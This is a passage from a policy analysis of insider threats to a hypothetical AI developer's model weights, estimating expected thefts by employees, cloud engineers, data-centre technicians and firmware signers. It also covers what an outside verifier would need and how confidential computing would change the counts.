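Expected thefts are two and a half times as high in the second case, but the headcount is 523 in both. The smaller counts don't reflect the difference in risk either. The 115 people with authorized or remote access account for 91% of expected thefts in the first case and 36% in the second. Whether Westmere can safely leave out technicians therefore depends on their theft rate, which it doesn't know. Technicians account for more than half of expected thefts once each one's yearly chance of theft passes about 0.03%.

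The headcount is also a poor guide to what Westmere should do next. If each technician has a 0.001% chance of stealing the weights, removing 100 technicians would cut the headcount by 19% but expected thefts by less than 1%. Keeping the 25 cloud engineers out of the servers would cut the headcount by only 5% but expected thefts by 20%.

This arithmetic still leaves out cooperation. Westmere's provider has 10,000 possible pairs of one engineer and one technician. If each pair had a one-in-a-million chance each year of stealing the weights together, that would add 0.01 expected thefts a year, more than technicians acting alone add in the first case. That rate is invented too, and most of these people will never meet, but with so many pairs, even a tiny chance can matter.

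Expert judgment might provide better inputs. For its 2024 report, RAND asked experts how feasible each method of attack was for each of five kinds of attacker, showed them the draft scores, and held workshops to debate the scores. A similar study could cover cloud engineers, technicians and firmware signers. Its scores would still be opinions, and they would measure only feasibility, while most people who could steal the weights would not try.

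Incident reports could eventually provide some evidence. Under the European Code, a signatory has to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that its model was involved. California's SB 53 requires a report of unauthorized access to weights only if it causes death or injury, so California officials might never learn that a technician had stolen a complete model.

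### What an outside verifier would need

A verifier is someone independent, such as an auditor or a regulator, who checks Westmere's figures. Each figure depends on records that a different company holds.

| Figure | Records the verifier needs | Who holds them | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 employees | Permission list, list of all copies, names of people who can change permissions | Westmere | Try to read the weights from an account that is not on the list |
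| 25 cloud engineers | Current and eligible members of powerful roles, emergency procedures, access logs | Cloud provider | Have an engineer outside the 25 try to get in |
| 400 technicians | Badge permissions, entry logs, contractors' staff lists | Provider and site operator | Take a sample of drives and try to read them |
| 8 firmware signers | Signing permissions and the number of approvals a release needs | Firmware vendor | Compare the firmware on a sample of servers with the vendor's official releases |

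The figure of 90 is the easiest to check, but the permission list can omit a stray copy of the weights. A verifier would therefore find the register of copies that the European Commission expects from signatories very useful.

The verifier has to check which cloud engineers could have had access, as well as which ones used it. The count was too low if the provider's logs show a 26th engineer on one of the servers, but logs showing only three don't prove that the other 22 were unable to get in. The verifier would also need the provider's consent, which Westmere would have to negotiate.

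The site operator has to keep track of whose badges open its doors, so the technicians who can enter a hall are easy to count. But a badge list doesn't show which of them could leave with a usable copy of the weights. Someone should also watch the doors for a few days to catch people using borrowed badges, and the count should be dated.

A firmware vendor has the least reason to cooperate, especially if Westmere is not its customer. AI developers that depend on the same signers could help by sharing one verifier. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, partly to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. Such a test would show that people without the signing key cannot install their own code, but not how many people can use the key.

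A verifier can show that a count is wrong by finding one more person with access, but can't prove that it is complete, because a search that finds nobody may have been too short. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which government teams attack important AI systems, including with insiders' credentials. A count would deserve more trust if several of these exercises found nobody missing from it than if an accountant had compared it with a list.

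The existing rules do not guarantee such a check. The European Code provides for regular outside security reviews only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate, and the company makes that judgment first.

### How working confidential computing would change the figures

Suppose Westmere turns on confidential computing on every server that holds the weights. It also runs its own key service, so the provider cannot release the keys. If this works as designed, the 25 cloud engineers can still log in to the servers, but they get only encrypted data. The count that includes remote access falls from 115 to 90.

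The effect on the firmware signers depends on what they sign. If five of them sign code for the management controller, which is outside the protected part of the server, and three sign code for the processor that enforces the protection, only the first five lose their route to the weights. Westmere now depends more on the other three, because a malicious update from any of them could undo the protection for everyone else.

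It is uncertain whether the 400 technicians count. Encryption does not change a count based on physical access, because they still have it. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial accelerators do not design their confidential computing to withstand physical attacks. They want future accelerators to control access to their own memory and detect tampering, but chipmakers need years to build such features. Until then, Westmere cannot take the technicians off a list of people with effective access just because it has turned on encryption.

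If the technicians' chance of theft stays at 0.001%, removing the 25 engineers and five signers would cut expected thefts by 24% at the invented rates used earlier. If it stays at 0.05%, the cut would be only 9%, because most of the danger would then come from the technicians, whom the protection was not designed to stop.

Confidential computing could also shorten the list of Westmere's own employees. If the approved software lets researchers use the model but never gives out the weights, most of the 90 could no longer copy them. The people who can approve new software or release the keys still could. A verifier would want their names and signed attestations from every server that holds the weights. If Westmere had left the protection off on one of those servers, perhaps to make debugging easier, any of the 25 engineers who could log in to it would count again.
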